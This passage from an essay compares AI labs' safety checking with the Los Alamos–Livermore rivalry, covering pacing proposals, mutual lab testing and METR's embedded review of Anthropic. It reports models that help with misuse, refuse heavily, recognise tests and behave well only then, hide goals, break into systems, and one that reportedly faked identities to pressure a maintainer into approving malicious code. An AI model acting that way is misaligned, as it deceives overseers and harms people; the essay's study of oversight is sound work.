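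A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. As Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools a slowdown would need. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories' reason, which also appears in the race models, was that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

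Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was speeding up because it now helps to build the next generation of AI, and that a more capable swarm like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
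2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second is harder because, as Amodei acknowledges, some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other.

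On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing in general. He rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and defended competition as a "Race to the Top". He wrote that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. This is useful testimony about how rivalry can spread good habits, but Amodei heads Anthropic, which benefits from the story.

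According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, though Michael Parekh's newsletter reports that the company is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. One would expect the gap between the two waiting periods from Fudenberg and Koh's models, since a company that waits alone loses ground to those that don't.

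Critics attacked the plan from both sides. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who wants AI companies to stop, compares the 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, so it draws others into both races. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to protect themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato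 Institute, argues for lighter rules and notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto.

The suspicion of capture is reasonable, but the bills in Congress do not seem to favour the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One would require a licence before any release. This resembles the second of Hadshar and Davidson's mixed designs, in which several companies need one body's approval. If such a bill passes, it will test their belief that a government can restrain several projects without merging them.

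### What would two public laboratories add?

The debate has mostly been about whether to have one government project or several companies. Proposals for a pair of public AI laboratories modeled on Los Alamos and Livermore are hard to find, although people often invoke the Manhattan Project.

Two rival government AI labs would have one clear advantage over competing companies, because a single owner could stop both. The companies Amodei describes need new legislation to slow down together. Eisenhower could suspend nuclear tests at both weapons laboratories with one decision, and neither could gain by continuing while the other stopped. The government would still have to expect a rush of work before the deadline, as happened with nuclear tests in 1958.

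A government could also order each laboratory to open its models and data to the other, which competitors would resist. Because both would serve the same country, neither should mind much if the other succeeded first. In the Oxford model, two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's take complete care once hostility falls to 0.5 or below. But laboratories that review each other's work learn how far ahead the other is, and with that knowledge the chance of disaster at hostility 0.5 is 42 percent. It falls to about 10 percent only when hostility is 0.1, so the two laboratories would need to care far more about the country's success than about their own. Such loyalty may not be automatic, given the Livermore joke that Los Alamos was the real enemy.

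A second government AI laboratory would do little to prevent the concentration of power. It would provide another source of technical advice, but both laboratories would answer to the same owner. Having two Soviet weapons institutes did not stop the ministry that owned them from overruling Andrei Sakharov. Congress and the press would do more than a second laboratory to limit the government's power, though secrecy would weaken their oversight.

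Public laboratories could also raise the risk if the companies keep developing AI. In the simplest version of the Oxford model, four fully hostile companies have a 75 percent chance of disaster, and adding two public laboratories that race as hard as the companies raises it to 83 percent. To reduce racing, the laboratories would have to replace the companies or stay out of the race.

In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, proposes an alternative in which the department's laboratories lend their supercomputers and experts to several competing AI companies at once. Idaho National Laboratory already does this for companies with rival nuclear reactor designs. Strict confidentiality agreements protect each company's secrets, so the laboratory may learn from all of the companies, but they do not learn from each other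 as Los Alamos and Livermore do.

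## How a rival laboratory could check an AI system

Los Alamos physicists who had doubts about Livermore's X-ray laser were able to make their own measurement because they ran their own tests and worked for the same government. AI companies have the skill to examine each other's models in much the same way, and two of them have tried it publicly.

### Two companies test each other

In June and July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Both companies used the ordinary interfaces that software developers pay for. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that they relaxed some safety filters to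 keep them from interfering with the tests.

The testers put the models in simulated situations to see whether they would help with misuse, flatter the user, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. No model seemed seriously misaligned. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the others to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of how often models make up facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and got more wrong.

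Anthropic found that its own model, Claude Opus 4, did worse than OpenAI's o3 on most of its measures, according to an unofficial summary of the *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. A company that has used a test throughout development has probably already fixed many of the problems that test can detect, so a rival's tests are more likely to reveal new ones.

The exercise changed little, however. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out, so part of the review concerned models it was already replacing. The testers also saw only the models' answers and could not inspect the weights, the training data, unreleased models or how each company used AI internally.

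The companies do not appear to have published a second round. Relations between them were also poor. That same August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool in breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

### What deeper access adds

An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 gives some idea of how much access matters. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they tested each other's models, and it failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result is unsurprising.

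Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a thorough test of a finished model comes too late. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, notes that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Agents running on the model might do harm inside the company, and the amount of harm depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. According to Apollo, testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

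### METR inside Anthropic

The deepest outside check so far came from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that measures what frontier models can do but does not build them. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work several times when, in May 2026, it published a review of the company's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

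METR's terms improved over the autumn. This table compares a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarised in September, with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and the assessment of November 2026.

| METR's work | What it could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 test, September | Ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit |
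| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the company's risk report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Research speed, November | Eleven weeks of work at the company, internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public |

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto what it publishes, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. Critics still saw a conflict of interest, pointed to the failures of financial auditors, and wanted stronger government supervision.

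The November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

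The published evidence is mainly an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

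METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative from the published version. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Before METR could reach a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

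Outsiders can still check whether the figures are consistent. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence, does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and computing kept its old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Experiments also need computing, so researchers would have to work more than three times as fast. If labour and computing matter equally, tripling the output of new methods takes 3 × 3 = 9 times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, since good ideas get harder to find.

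In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster, which is close to the index's figure. But they voted with emoji, and the polls and the index both come from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

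METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was not false, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

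Livermore's X-ray laser programme needed this kind of correction in 1984. Los Alamos had no right then to read what Livermore was telling Washington, whereas METR could read both versions and publish its objection.

Access also changed the evaluators' minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He repeats a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which would let lawmakers see the redacted material without helping competitors.

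Preparing for a check can also uncover mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems, and had reported three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, and Anthropic identified a fourth case in that set. Weapons designers also found many of their own mistakes while preparing for a review.

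### Government testers

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, opened in November 2023 and grew out of a £100 million taskforce. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and was originally the US AI Safety Institute. Congress initially allowed it up to $10 million.

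Neither the American nor the British AI safety institute had legal power to demand access to a model when it was founded. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major models before and after release, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies.

The American and British testers have done their most useful work by going beyond the public product. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American testers had found two weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent that, combined with another attack, could let an intruder take over the agent's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The British team received versions of OpenAI's models without the usual safeguards, along with the written reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse.

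Testing has its own hazards, as experiments with plutonium did. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account that, during a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The American centre is in a more awkward position because it belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The finding may well be right, but the centre would be a more convincing checker if it published equally blunt comparisons of American models.

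### A test that the model can recognise

A nuclear test usually settled how powerful a warhead was, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is safe. Anthropic's researchers called the science of alignment evaluation "new and far from mature" in 2025, and researchers have had to keep up with fast-changing models since. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Once models answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, it can no longer measure further improvement.

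Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of a thousand realistic situations. A tester who tries 1,000 situations has about a 37 percent chance of missing it, and would need to try about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Unlike a warhead, an AI model may also be able to tell a test from real use. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If a model recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those, the tester needs five times as many tests to find the same number of failures as if it recognised none.

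| How often the model misbehaves in real use | Attempts needed if it recognises no tests | Attempts needed if it recognises four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 |

If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough to show how it behaves when it isn't being tested. A second laboratory helps if its tests look different to the model. Two laboratories that write similar artificial scenarios would miss the same problems, even if both were honest.

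An AI model is much easier to check than a warhead because a company can hand over an exact copy. The checker can run the same test thousands of times, change one detail and run it again. Los Alamos had to measure a different explosion from Livermore's, and each one cost millions of dollars. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

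### Skill, secrets and customers

Los Alamos and Livermore were about equally skilled. The government owned both laboratories' secrets, so it could order one to open its files to the other without commercial harm to either.

AI companies are also about equally skilled, but they compete for the same customers. Anthropic made the redactions because the evidence would be too useful to competitors, so it is unlikely to show that evidence to OpenAI's scientists. METR could see it largely because METR has no model of its own to improve. Companies can therefore test each other's finished products, but somebody else has to do the deeper check of how a company trains and uses AI.

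Competition also gives a company a reason to publicise the faults it finds in a competitor's model, and gives readers a reason to discount them. Two firms that test each other regularly might instead test leniently. The 2025 tests don't show signs of this, but a single round is weak evidence of how companies would behave once they expected retaliation.

### What a public laboratory would need

A public AI laboratory could avoid some of these problems because it would not compete for customers. It would need much less computing power to check models than to build them, because running a model takes far less than training one. METR used free computing power from Anthropic for its assessment, mostly to analyse data. A public laboratory should buy its own, so that the company under review cannot reduce the supply. It would need a great deal more to train models with planted faults and practise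 finding them.

Staff would be harder to get. During METR's assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A public laboratory would face the same problem constantly, because the people best able to judge a company's research are also those the company most wants to hire. The laboratory could require staff to wait before joining a company they had examined, but that would make recruiting even harder.

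The laboratory would also need a legal right of access. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. The Livermore teams that assess Los Alamos warheads do not depend on the goodwill of Los Alamos, because the law requires the yearly assessment. Even with full access, checkers might do better to work on the company's premises, as METR's staff now do, because every copy of a model's weights kept elsewhere is another target for thieves.

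The choice of sponsor for the checking laboratory may matter most, and it is the easiest thing to get wrong. Cold War laboratories worked hardest on whatever the armed services rewarded, and the checking laboratory would probably do the same. If the officials who fund it also want to announce that American AI leads the world, its staff will soon learn that reports of serious faults are unwelcome. Its budget would have to depend on finding real faults, including in systems the government uses. Paying for each fault reported would produce false alarms, like Livermore's mistaken verdict on the W88, so someone else would have to confirm the faults.

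### Can a builder be a fair judge?

The strongest objection is to letting the checker also build AI models. A laboratory with its own model has a reason to find fault with competing ones, and might be slow to condemn a risky method it uses itself. It could also learn valuable secrets while checking a company and use them in its own work, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. A government laboratory could meet that standard and still compete with the company.

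The history of nuclear power supports the objection. The AEC both promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety, and critics came to think that no agency could do both. In 1974 Congress passed a law abolishing the AEC, which gave reactor safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the weapons laboratories to a different agency.

But the weapons laboratories are also the main evidence that checkers benefit from building such systems themselves, because the scientists who checked each other's warheads designed warheads too. Building something teaches people where it tends to go wrong. METR has shown that an organisation without frontier models can catch a miscounted survey and a misleading phrase. However, its estimate of Anthropic's speed relied on Anthropic's records and interviews, since it did not ask to try the unreleased models. People who had trained such models might have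 known what else to ask for.

A public laboratory could build models for practice and research without competing to have the best one. Companies would have less reason to fear it, and its staff would keep some of their skill. But its experience would always lag behind the companies' newest methods, which most need checking. To close that gap, the laboratory would need the companies' secrets or a frontier programme of its own, and either would give the companies good reason to deny it access.
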